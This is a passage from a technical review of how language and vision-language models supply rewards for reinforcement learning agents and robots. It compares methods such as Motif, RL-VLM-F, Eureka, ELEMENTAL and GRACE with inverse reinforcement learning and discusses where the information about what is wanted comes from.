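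The behaviour also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers reworded it but kept almost the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference when the goal was a high game score. No one could have predicted from the two prompts which would produce the hallucinating agent.

### Labelling events during play

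Motif needs recordings before it can start, and collecting them took a billion steps of training on the game score. If a usable score already exists, there is less need for a language model to supply a reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, which needs no earlier recordings because it labels messages from the agent's own games while it trains.

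The agent plays about 30,000 steps a second, far too many for a language model to label, so ONI sends new messages to a separate server. There, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model labels them as fast as it can while the agent keeps playing. Over two billion steps, the server labelled about 810,000 messages, or roughly one for every 2,500 steps.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to turn the labels into a reward. The first stores a "helpful" or "unhelpful" label for each message and looks it up when the message appears again. The second trains a network to predict that label for unfamiliar messages. The third learns a reward from pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry model, as Motif does. The second method matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well, and the third did not significantly improve on the second.

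So Motif's success may depend less on comparison than its design suggests. Early in NetHack, the same few messages keep appearing, and it is usually obvious whether each one is good news. Even the lookup table performed nearly as well as the other methods. But when the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, its performance collapsed, while the trained network's held up. The researchers expect comparisons to help more where events are more varied.

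Understanding the goal sentence did matter. ONI produced clearly different agents for "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and the reverse. A method that used less computation, matching the words of the goal to the words of the messages, produced two agents that behaved almost identically because both goals contain nearly the same words.

### Comparing camera images

Because robots don't display captions, Wang and colleagues' RL-VLM-F gives a vision-language model (VLM) pairs of camera images and one sentence describing the goal. The VLM first describes both images and how well each achieves the goal. A second prompt includes this answer, and the VLM picks the image that better achieves the goal, or neither. The system discards pairs for which the VLM picks neither. On three of four tasks, skipping the written analysis made the final policy worse.

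Training alternates between the policy and the reward network. The system stores images as the policy practises, the VLM labels random pairs of them, and the reward network trains on the labels. The system then recalculates the rewards for all stored experience, because the old values came from an earlier version of the network.

The researchers tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. It beat CLIP's image–text match on all seven. It also beat a version in which the same VLM scored each image from 0 to 1. Scoring failed on the drawer task because the drawer is shut in nearly every image early in training, so the VLM gave nearly every image a 0 and the reward network learned to output 0 for everything. A comparison can still rank two poor attempts if one is slightly better.

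The vision-language model labelled pairs of images more accurately when they differed more in true progress, and its errors and "neither" answers were most common when the images were similar. Random pairs of images from a learning robot include many easy ones, and these were enough to train the reward, although it was noisy and had many small false peaks along a successful drawer opening.

For reference, the researchers also trained policies on comparisons made with each benchmark's own reward function. RL-VLM-F matched or beat these policies on six tasks, all but cloth folding. It did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, probably because the handwritten reward includes points for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. On the three robot-arm tasks, however, the researchers helped the VLM focus on the object by making the arm invisible in the simulated images. Doing the same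 with a real camera would require further image processing.

Wang and colleagues contrast their method with IRL because theirs learns a reward without demonstrations. *Preference VLM* (2025), which uses image–text matching, finds such matching too coarse for handling objects and argues that a general model needs fine-tuning on human feedback.

A single image also can't show how the robot moved. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) instead compares short sequences, using the first, middle and last image of each. Three images were a compromise between capturing the movement and limiting the number of images per query.

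### Fitting the numbers in reward code

Comparisons can also correct poorly chosen weights in reward code written by a language model. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) kept the reward terms that GPT-4 wrote and fitted their weights to GPT-4's rankings of the robot's resulting behaviour.

Suppose a drawer reward gives 1 point for touching the handle and up to 1 point for opening the drawer. In one attempt, the hand holds the handle but the drawer stays shut, which earns 1. In another, the hand opens the drawer by 30% and slips off, which earns 0.3. The Bradley–Terry model gives the second attempt a 33% chance of being preferred. If GPT-4 ranks it first, the weight on opening should rise. Raising that weight to 5 gives the second attempt 1.5 points and a 62% chance of being preferred. These numbers are invented, but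 the researchers saw this pattern in their cabinet tasks, where the robot kept holding the handle until the updates increased the reward for pulling.

In the full method, the robot trains on the current reward for a while. GPT-4 then receives a text description of several attempts, with the value of each reward term at the last step, and ranks them. A search over the weights looks for values that bring the reward's ranking closer to GPT-4's. If the two rankings already agree and the robot still fails, GPT-4 suggests which weight to raise or lower. The method uses only the direction of the change, because the researchers found the model unreliable with exact numbers.

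This closely resembles Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, with a model's ranking in place of the expert's demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues draw the parallel themselves and assume the ranking agrees with what a human demonstrator would want.

On six simulated tasks, policies trained with the adjusted rewards performed about as well as those trained with expert-written rewards, or better. The rankings seem to account for only part of the gain. On a chair-pushing task, the success rate was 69% with GPT-4's original weights, 74% with updates from rankings alone, 76% with GPT-4's suggested directions alone, and 84% with both.

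The researchers also report a large advantage over Eureka, with success rates of 100% against 0% on opening a door and 95% against 0.24% on opening a pair of scissors. I don't think we can learn much about Eureka from this comparison, because its policies trained for only five passes before each revision, and the researchers observed that these tasks often need hundreds or thousands of passes before the success rate changes at all.

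### What a choice leaves out

A preference label records which behaviour is better, but not by how much. If three attempts leave a drawer shut, 10% open and fully open, a consistent judge ranks them in that order, from worst to best. The labels would be the same if the middle attempt had left the drawer 90% open. The difference between 10% and 90% matters when the robot has to choose between a cautious plan that always reaches the middle result and a risky one that opens the drawer fully half the time and otherwise leaves it shut. The risky plan opens the drawer 50% on average, so it is better than the cautious plan if the middle result is 10% and worse if it is 90%.

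The Bradley–Terry model can partly recover the size of the gap between two behaviours from disagreement, since a judge picking $A$ 73% of the time implies a smaller gap than picking it 99% of the time. But disagreement measures how hard the two are to tell apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Zeng and colleagues note that their method treats every ranking as equally strong, although a rare success at inserting a peg should count for much more than a slightly better failure.

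Choices also leave the zero point of the reward undefined, as the scores of 102 and 101 illustrated. If episodes can end early, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes what the robot should do, because a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. A preferred attempt may still be a failure, so developers need a separate test for when the task is done.

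### One comparison for each objective

A choice between two behaviours may also hide a trade-off. If one walking robot keeps to the commanded speed and another is steadier, an overall label depends on how much weight the judge gives each quality, but it doesn't record that weighting. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5-mini read the recorded states of two walks by a simulated four-legged robot and compare them separately for speed, stability and smoothness. A network with three outputs learns a score for each.

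To check the labels, the researchers compared 100 pairs with the ranking implied by an expert-written reward function, or by the relevant part of it:

| Prompting method | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall choice | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP, an earlier system with one overall choice | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three separate choices | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
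| MAPL, a prompt for each choice, repeated queries | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the overall choices were not much better than chance. The last two rows are the fairer comparison, because the overall figures and the separate ones use different reference rankings. MAPL's gain in those two rows comes from some mixture of separate prompts and repeated queries.

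The reward at each step is the change in a weighted sum of the three scores since the previous step, and the subtraction cancels any constant the labels left undefined. On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, policies trained this way followed the commanded speed at least as well as policies trained on the expert reward. Leaving out any of the three objectives made the result much worse, and a robot trained on the speed score alone hardly learned to walk.

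GPT-5-mini judges each objective, but people still decide how much each one counts, so Chen, Lin and colleagues overstate somewhat when they say this method eliminates reward engineering for each task. The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.5 for speed, 1 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness, and raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles. The prompts also contain trade-offs. Under the smoothness prompt, for example, a walk without stumbles should win even if its movements are slightly less smooth.

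### Criticising a robot that succeeded

Robots can complete a task in a way nobody wants, such as handing a person scissors blades first. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a VLM could notice such faults without a list of what to look for. They recorded 175 videos of household tasks, mostly using a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper, and built 114 test cases, each pairing a flawed success with a good one.

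The January 2024 version of GPT-4V identified 69% of the faults that people had marked, but only 62% of its criticisms were valid. Most of the invalid ones described events that hadn't happened. It also criticised all but 7 of the 114 good videos, so it would have been close to useless as a source of yes-or-no rewards for good behaviour.

GPT-4V chose the good video over the flawed one in 95.6% of pairs. The researchers then tested it on pairs in which neither video was better. When both videos had the same fault, it never called them equal. When it was given a good video and its mirror image, it called them equal only 3.7% of the time, and otherwise reported a nonexistent flaw in one of them. A forced choice can therefore hide a model's errors about what the videos show, as long as one video really is better. Late in training, when most attempts are about equally good, many of the labels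 from such a model would be noise.

GPT-4V's main difficulty was recognising what happened in the videos. When the researchers gave the text model GPT-4 a written account of each flawed video, it located and explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases, though the accounts already identified the relevant events. When people told GPT-4V which events in its criticisms had not occurred, 98% of its remaining criticisms were valid. Newer VLMs probably misperceive less, but these figures don't measure the improvement.

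A written criticism can also specify what a robot should change, which a preference label can't. Guan and colleagues passed the criticisms to a language model that writes control programs for a real arm. The arm turned the scissors around after one comment, and after about five it had loosened its grip enough to stop crushing a piece of bread. It did less well with a spoon that dripped pasta sauce on the counter. The robot hadn't waited for the sauce to run off, but the criticism mentioned only the drips. The new program therefore changed the spoon's path without adding a wait.

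## What demonstrations are still used for

Robots still need demonstrations, and the largest robot policies learn from tens of thousands of hours of them. It is harder to say whether language models have replaced IRL, because few people seem to have been using IRL for robot rewards, as the survey by Booth and colleagues suggested.

### The missing comparison with IRL

The papers that introduced reward code mostly compare it with methods other than IRL, although they might be expected to show it beating IRL if it had taken over. Text2Reward compares its rewards with expert-written ones, and Eureka compares its rewards with expert-written ones, a sparse reward and Language to Rewards.

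Later papers used the earlier ones as baselines. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced CARD in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* and compared it with an expert-written reward, Language to Rewards, Text2Reward and Eureka. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared their method with Language to Rewards and Eureka in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*. Both papers dismiss IRL when reviewing related work. Sun and colleagues object that it needs "expensive expert demonstrations", and Heng and colleagues add that the inferred reward may be neither unique nor interpretable.

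The objection that demonstrations take too much effort to collect is reasonable when a person has to operate a real robot, but weaker in the simulators where these papers ran their tests. If a benchmark comes with an expert-written reward, anyone can easily produce demonstrations by training a policy on that reward and recording it. Eureka also needs human input, but from someone who can write a test for success rather than someone who can do the task, as IRL requires.

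There is little direct evidence on how language-model rewards compare with IRL when IRL has enough demonstrations. Sontakke and colleagues did compare RoboCLIP with two IRL methods, GAIL and AIRL, but they gave each method only one demonstration.

Researchers disagree about what counts as IRL, so counting publications would not show whether it has been displaced. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review the training of chatbots on human feedback as a form of IRL. By that definition IRL is thriving, but much of the data consists of preference labels rather than demonstrations. Their table of problem settings lists training on human preferences separately from IRL.

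### Copying first, then practising

Training for large robot policies usually starts with behaviour cloning. Most are vision-language-action models, which are VLMs adapted to output motor commands. Given camera images and an instruction, the model learns to predict what the person operating the robot did next.

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds such policies, reports that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's remedy, a training method called Recap. The policy first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks. It then copies demonstrations of one target task, such as making espresso, and practises that task on real robots. Each practice attempt gets a label for success or failure, and an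 expert sometimes takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.

The reward comes from a fixed formula that is the same for every task:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. A robot maximises this reward by succeeding as quickly as possible.

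The reward is too sparse to show which movements helped, so Amin and colleagues train a second network, the value function $V$, to predict the return from each moment onwards. For a successful episode, this is minus the number of steps left. The value function first learns from the demonstrations, so its early labels come from the clock, much like those of the progress models trained by Wu and colleagues. The network can then estimate how much better or worse a stretch of $N$ steps went than expected, which is called the advantage:

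$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs 300 more steps to finish, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The robot spent 50 steps and got 80 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is +30. If the robot instead dropped the cup and the new prediction is 400, the advantage is −150.

The policy then trains on all the recordings again, including the failures. Each action now has a short text label marking its advantage as positive or negative, relative to a threshold for the task. When the robot works, the prompt specifies positive actions. Expert corrections always count as positive, which assumes the experts correct well.

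Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. On the simpler task of folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised completions per hour by 50% without any corrections. Assembling boxes took more human effort, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round.

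The copied policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. Amin and colleagues changed the success label to count only folds with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time without new demonstrations or corrections. They acknowledge that their system still relies on people for labels, corrections and resetting the scene between attempts.

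The demonstrations train the policy to move and the value function to predict how long a task takes. This is not IRL, because no algorithm infers what the demonstrator was trying to maximise. Sun and van der Schaar class this kind of problem separately, as learning from demonstrations when the reward is known but hard to reach. Their example is Go, where winning is easy to define but almost impossible to achieve by random play.

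Physical Intelligence released a successor, π0.7, in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues train the model by imitation on good demonstrations as well as failures, corrections and attempts by earlier models, including some from the previous model's reinforcement learning runs. To keep the policy from averaging good and bad behaviour, each episode is labelled with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and people mark the segments that contain mistakes. At run time, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a length near the short end of the range for that task.

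This single model performed about as well as the separate policies that Recap had trained for laundry, espresso and boxes, and it completed more per hour on varied laundry and on boxes. It was not trained to maximise a reward, but it benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning by copying policies that had been trained that way. It performed worse when the researchers left out either the attempts by earlier models or the information about length, quality and mistakes.

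A language model can also help with demonstrations by describing them. Xiaomi (2026) trained a policy on more than 100,000 hours of object handling recorded without a robot. This was too much to label by hand, so a VLM described how the gripper and objects changed in each short clip. A later training stage added more than 7,200 hours of the company's own robot recordings from real homes, along with other robot data.

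Abbeel and Ng needed only ten minutes of driving to teach five styles, so the effort of collecting demonstrations can't be the whole reason robot makers seldom use IRL. Demonstrations collected for a large policy serve many tasks, and the same recordings can also train models that estimate progress on a task. RoboReward, for example, turned successful demonstrations into artificial failures for this purpose.

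### Features from a model, weights from demonstrations

Some researchers have combined language models with IRL. Abbeel and Ng's method needs a person to choose the features of the reward, and reward code needs someone or something to choose the weights. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen and Gombolay, 2024) uses a VLM to write the features and IRL to fit the weights to demonstrations.

The VLM, GPT-4o, receives the simulator's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration. These are a single image overlaying several moments of the movement for a walking robot, or four separate frames for an arm opening a cabinet. GPT-4o writes a Python function that returns a list of features $\phi(s)$, and the reward is their weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi(s)$, where the weights are initially equal.

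The weights then change according to the difference between the demonstrations and the robot's current policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

This is the rule behind Ziebart's method, except that ELEMENTAL estimates the second term by running a policy that it trains on the current reward between updates. It also rescales the change so that its absolute values add up to 1, then does the same to the weights.

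Suppose a drawer task has two features, how far open the drawer is and how close the hand is to the handle, each with a weight of 0.5. Over an episode, the demonstrations total 60 for opening and 80 for closeness. The robot mostly holds the handle, so its totals are 10 and 90. The differences are 50 and −10, which rescale to 0.83 and −0.17. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.583 and 0.483, or 0.55 and 0.45 after rescaling. The reward now gives slightly more weight to opening the drawer, and updates continue until the totals match or the training budget runs out.

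GPT-4o then receives both sets of totals and revises the features. The totals can show that the robot fails to match a feature, but they are less likely to show that a feature is missing, because a policy could match every listed total and still differ from the demonstrations in some way the list leaves out.

Chen and Gombolay tested ELEMENTAL on the nine Isaac tasks that Ma and colleagues had used for Eureka, with five demonstrations per task. The table shows the best of three runs for five of these tasks. Each task is scored on its own scale, and higher is better.

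| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Cabinet | Allegro hand | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.63 |
| Behaviour cloning | −0.05 | −0.43 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −1.19 |
| IRL without the VLM | 0.88 | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −1.87 |
| Eureka with GPT-4o | 6.88 | 3.78 | 0.21 | 11.12 | −0.22 |
| ELEMENTAL | 8.49 | 4.70 | 0.36 | 22.97 | −0.30 |
| Benchmark's own reward | 7.00 | 5.07 | 0.40 | 23.70 | −0.27 |

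With only five demonstrations, IRL without the VLM was close to useless on most tasks. Chen and Gombolay believe ELEMENTAL is the first successful use of IRL on this benchmark. If so, Eureka did not displace IRL on these tasks, because IRL had not yet worked on them.

ELEMENTAL beat Eureka on eight of the nine tasks, with an average gain of 42.3%. That average includes a 100% gain that the researchers assigned for a second robot hand, for which Eureka produced no working code in six runs. Without that task, the average gain is about 35%. ELEMENTAL also ran for an average of 168 minutes, compared with 68 for Eureka, so a longer Eureka search might have closed some of the gap.

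The two methods also received different information. ELEMENTAL's demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, presumably on the benchmark's own reward, so they carried information about that reward that a sentence could not convey. The experiment supports adding demonstrations to a language-based method when good ones are available. It doesn't test demonstrations from people who make mistakes or do the task in different ways, a harder case that Chen and Gombolay leave to future work.

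The value of the demonstration pictures is less clear. Without them, the score on the cabinet task fell from 0.36 to zero. On the Allegro hand it fell only from 22.97 to 18.52, and replacing the picture with a random one gave 20.75. Feedback mattered more, since the Allegro hand scored 0.02 with only one round of features.

Chen and Gombolay also measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the benchmark's reward. On a task where a robot balances a ball, ELEMENTAL's correlation was 0.85 and Eureka's was −0.53, yet their policies scored 464 and 454. On this task, as in BIRD's tests, similarity to the benchmark's reward predicted performance poorly.

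GPT-4o's training data may have included the benchmark's published rewards, so the researchers also tested altered versions of the ant task. In three separate versions, they reversed the order of the state variables, reduced gravity, and changed the goal to running backwards. ELEMENTAL beat Eureka on all three, with the largest gap on running backwards (9.30 against 5.62). Demonstrations would also help most with this change, if the researchers recorded new ones for it.

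### Reward code that explains an expert

ELEMENTAL still needs a description of the task. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer the reward from recordings alone. The model receives examples of expert and random behaviour, then writes Python functions meant to give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others.

The search ranks these functions with a formula from AIRL:

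$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1-D_r)], \qquad D_r = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

$D_r$ is the probability that a state came from the expert, according to reward $r$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives $D_r = 0.94$ and a reward of −3 gives $D_r = 0.09$. A good reward function therefore gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the rest.

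AIRL improves a neural network by following the gradient of this formula. Python code has no such gradient, so GRACE keeps a population of functions instead. It picks one, favouring those that rank higher, and shows the language model the function's code, some states the function scored incorrectly and the rewards it gave them. The model writes a corrected version, and GRACE keeps the best functions. Unlike Eureka, GRACE needs no test for success, only recordings known to come from the expert.

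GRACE can also train a policy on the best reward function and add recordings of its behaviour to the non-expert set. These recordings can show ways of earning reward that never appeared in random behaviour. They become less informative as the policy approaches the expert's standard, because good behaviour then also counts as non-expert. In the experiments that used this step, GRACE revised the reward function only when the function did poorly at separating the new recordings from the expert's.

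The first test used BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to a red ball". GRACE had eight expert trajectories per task, and GAIL had 2,000. The table gives success rates for policies trained on each reward.

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object by location | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
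| Open the matching door (new task) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

This is a striking result for so few demonstrations, but the two methods received different inputs. GRACE's code read a grid that lists the type and colour of every object, while GAIL's reward network learned from images. Episodes in BabyAI also end on success, so the researchers used only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example. GRACE therefore had to infer a test for success, which is simpler than inferring how a driver trades off speed against comfort.

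The researchers invented three tasks, including the matching-door task, so that the language model could not have seen them before. GRACE's reward separated expert from non-expert states perfectly on every BabyAI task, but on the matching-door task, the policy trained on it succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. On the two-door task, an early reward was also correct but too sparse, and the policy got stuck. The researchers solved this by giving the model full expert trajectories and asking for a reward that rises steadily along them.

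GRACE performed worse on simulated walking robots, whose states are long lists of numbers. The figures below are average returns over five training runs, measured with the benchmark's own reward.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
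| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE beat GAIL on all four robots when GAIL had ten demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, GAIL and AIRL beat GRACE on the humanoid, the most complex robot, and the results for the walker were too variable to separate the methods. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model can't reason well about long lists of numbers. They also consider neural networks better suited to camera images. GRACE reduces the need for demonstrations but adds considerable computation, because each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

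The third test used recordings of people operating the clock app on an Android phone, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight for each of two stopwatch tasks. The resulting reward again separated the recordings perfectly. But the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calendar, so recognising the clock app would be enough to reject most of them. The language model could also discard expert screens as irrelevant, so the definition of success came partly from the model.

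The main baselines for GRACE were GAIL, AIRL and the true reward, so these results show what a language model can add to IRL, but not whether eight demonstrations are more useful than one sentence describing the task.

### Where people still infer rewards

The case for IRL is strongest where people produce demonstrations anyway and would struggle to put what they want into words, as in route planning. Drivers leave a record of every trip, the road network is already known, and few people could state how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid a difficult junction. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) extended methods like Ziebart's from one city to the world's roads and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality.

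Sun and van der Schaar mention driving and acrobatic movement as other skills that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. A 2022 paper, *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a car that generates possible paths, removes unsafe ones with a fixed filter, and chooses among the rest with a score learned from human driving. For human movement, *AMP* (2021) trains a network to distinguish motion-capture recordings from a simulated character's movements, much as GAIL does. The character earns reward for movements that the network classifies as recorded, and a separate handwritten reward specifies the task. These papers show that IRL and closely related methods worked in their fields, but they are too old to show how widely companies use these methods in 2026.

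## Where the information about what is wanted comes from

A working reward function has four parts, which may come from different people or models. For a robot that opens a drawer, the goal is an open drawer. The variables are the measurements that show the robot's progress, such as the drawer's opening and the hand's position. The trade-offs determine how much speed matters relative to other concerns, such as not spilling the contents. Shaping is the points given for steps, such as touching the handle, that are wanted only because they help the robot reach the goal.

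In IRL, the demonstrator supplies the goal and the trade-offs. The newer methods divide the work differently:

| Method | Goal | Variables | Trade-offs | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL (Abbeel and Ng) | Demonstrator | Person who chose the features | Demonstrator, through the fitted weights | No separate source |
| Language to Rewards | User's instruction | Researchers who wrote the reward terms | Researchers' default weights | Language model, by selecting terms |
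| Eureka | Task description and fitness function | Simulator's programmers | Language model proposes, fitness function ranks | Language model proposes, fitness function ranks |
| Motif | Language model's training, plus hints in the prompt | Game's programmers, who wrote the messages | Language model's choices between messages | The same choices, plus the researchers' reduction for repeated messages |
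| RoboReward | Task instruction | VLM, from camera images | Researchers' five-level rubric | Partial credit in the rubric |
| ENPIRE | Person's task description and labelled recordings | Coding agent, which wrote the detector | Almost none, since the reward is 0 or 1 | None in the reward, but resets put the robot near the hard step |

In every row of the table, people supply some of the information about what is wanted. Motif relies most on the language model for the goal. That information comes from both the text on which developers first trained the model and preference tuning, in which developers train a model further on people's judgements of its answers. Motif's results can't show how much of the model's preference for opened doors comes from each.

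The person's part in ENPIRE is quite specific, even though its row looks the most automatic. For the pins, the task description sets a reward of 1 if the pin is fully inserted and held in place, and 0 otherwise. The person also sets targets for the detector's precision (the share of reported successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that it reports). A person who demands high precision and accepts lower recall is judging a false success to be worse than a missed one. Xiao and colleagues treat safety as a fixed limit rather than weighing it against speed in the reward, and a robot that crosses the limit fails the attempt immediately.

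### What the fitness functions contain

Ma and colleagues stress that Eureka needs no task-specific prompts or reward templates, but each of its 29 tasks came with a fitness function from the benchmark's designers. These functions include decisions that are missing from the task descriptions.

According to its description, one of the two-handed tasks is to hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other and pour the water from the kettle into the bucket. The fitness function returns 1 if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, but it doesn't measure the water. In another task, the robot has to push two blocks to their goals. The robot scores 1 if both arrive, 0.5 if only the left one does, and 0 if only the right one does. Nothing in the description makes the left block more important, so the unequal scoring is probably an accident. Eureka's search would still favour rewards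 that get the left block to its goal first.

The two sources conflict in a third task, DoorOpenInward. Its description says that an open door has to be closed, but its fitness function returns 1 when the distance it measures at the door handles is more than 0.5, which presumably means that the door is open. GPT-4 received both the name and the contradictory description, so it could write rewards for either outcome. The search kept whichever reward led to the larger distance, so the fitness function determined the goal.

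Most methods that revise rewards after training a policy depend on a benchmark score. BIRD's developers list 12 such methods, and their implementations of eight use a benchmark score to rank the candidate rewards. One of the eight, REvolve, originally used human preferences.

### Starting from a human reward

Several experiments change one source of information while keeping most of the others fixed. In one, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's first generated reward with the one written by the benchmark's designers, then let the search continue as usual. On all the two-handed tasks they tried, the result was better than both the designers' reward and ordinary Eureka.

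The kettle task shows what each side contributed. The designers' reward subtracts the distances between the fingertips and the two handles. Once both hands are close enough, it also adds this term, where $d$ is the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle:

$$0.5 - 2d$$

The term is negative whenever $d$ is more than 0.25. A robot therefore loses reward by gripping both handles while the kettle is still far from the bucket. In the training log, the left hand mostly hovered just outside the threshold, as one would expect if moving closer reduced the reward, and the success rate stayed near zero.

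GPT-4 kept the designers' variables and their condition on the hands. It changed the term to $1 - 2d$, multiplied it by 5 and cut the effect of the finger distances to less than a third. Gripping now increases the reward at up to twice the previous distance. The success rate rose from 11% with the designers' reward to 91% after this one revision.

Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. The kettle example fits that explanation, since the designers supplied the variables and the language model improved the reward shaping. The fitness function still defined success, whether or not the kettle held water.

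### Rewards that don't resemble the human ones

Ma and colleagues also tested whether Eureka was only restating the designers' rewards. They computed both rewards at every step of a training run and measured the correlation between them. On the Isaac tasks, most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet the policy trained on Eureka's reward did much better than the one trained on the designers' reward. The researchers conclude that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design that may run against human intuition.

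The published examples support a more modest reading. For opening a cabinet drawer, one of Eureka's rewards had a correlation of −0.30 with the designers' reward and a normalised score of nearly 12, on a scale where the designers' reward would normally score 1. The main term in Eureka's reward is $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open. That term is 1 when the drawer is shut, about 55 at an opening of 0.2, and about 2,400 at 0.39, where the fitness function starts to count the drawer as open. The other two terms never exceed 1.

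This reward has the same goal as any sensible drawer reward, but it grows extremely fast near the end. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so a reward with this shape can correlate weakly with a gentler one that favours the same outcome. The shape alone doesn't explain why the correlation was negative, but neither figure shows that the language model's reward defines success differently.

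The other example looks partly like a lucky mistake. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, which the simulator describes with four numbers called a quaternion. Eureka's code multiplies each number in the object's quaternion by the matching number in the target's, adds up the results and treats the sum as a distance. But the sum is 1 or −1 when the object is correctly aligned, because every orientation has two equivalent quaternions, and 0 when the object is half a turn away. After the code's later steps, the reward for correct alignment is either 1 or about 1.65, depending on which quaternion the simulator uses, and the reward for being half a turn away is also 1. Eureka's reward still scored 45% better than the designers' on the normalised scale. The fitness function measured only how well the finished policy performed, so the error did not count against it.

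### Taking the fitness function away

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the fitness function with a person's comments on the robot's behaviour. GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time to make a humanoid run, and the person described in everyday language what the trained robot did wrong.

At first, the robot moved by squatting and jumping forward. After the person commented on this, it alternated its legs but kept its torso so low that the person compared it to a duck. The next version hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then wrote a reward that discouraged hopping but deleted the penalty for a low torso that it had added earlier, so the person asked it to restore the penalty. The researchers wanted feedback that required no expertise. Most of the feedback required none, but the person had to read the code to notice the deleted penalty.

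Twenty students from outside the research then compared a video of the resulting robot with one of the best robot from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the one shaped by comments, although it ran somewhat slower. The fitness function for this task measures only forward progress, so the trade of some speed for a steadier gait came from the comments. The study compared only one robot from each method, so it can't show how reliably comments improve a gait, but it does show that the fitness function left out something people cared about.

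*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) requires even less from the person. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and the person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. Before the next round, the model receives the code for the two corresponding reward functions, records of how the reward components changed during training, and a summary of how earlier winners differed from one another.

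The researchers count the person's choices as 49 comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four, which makes 45 over five rounds. Picking an overall winner from the five best takes four more. The person so supplies at most 49 bits about what they want. Methods that learn a reward network from preferences alone need far more comparisons. On a task where a robot hand rotates an object, the best of three such methods scored 0.32 after 15,000 comparisons, while ICPL scored 13.2 after 49. The language model supplied most of the missing information, from the task description, the environment code and what it had learned in training.

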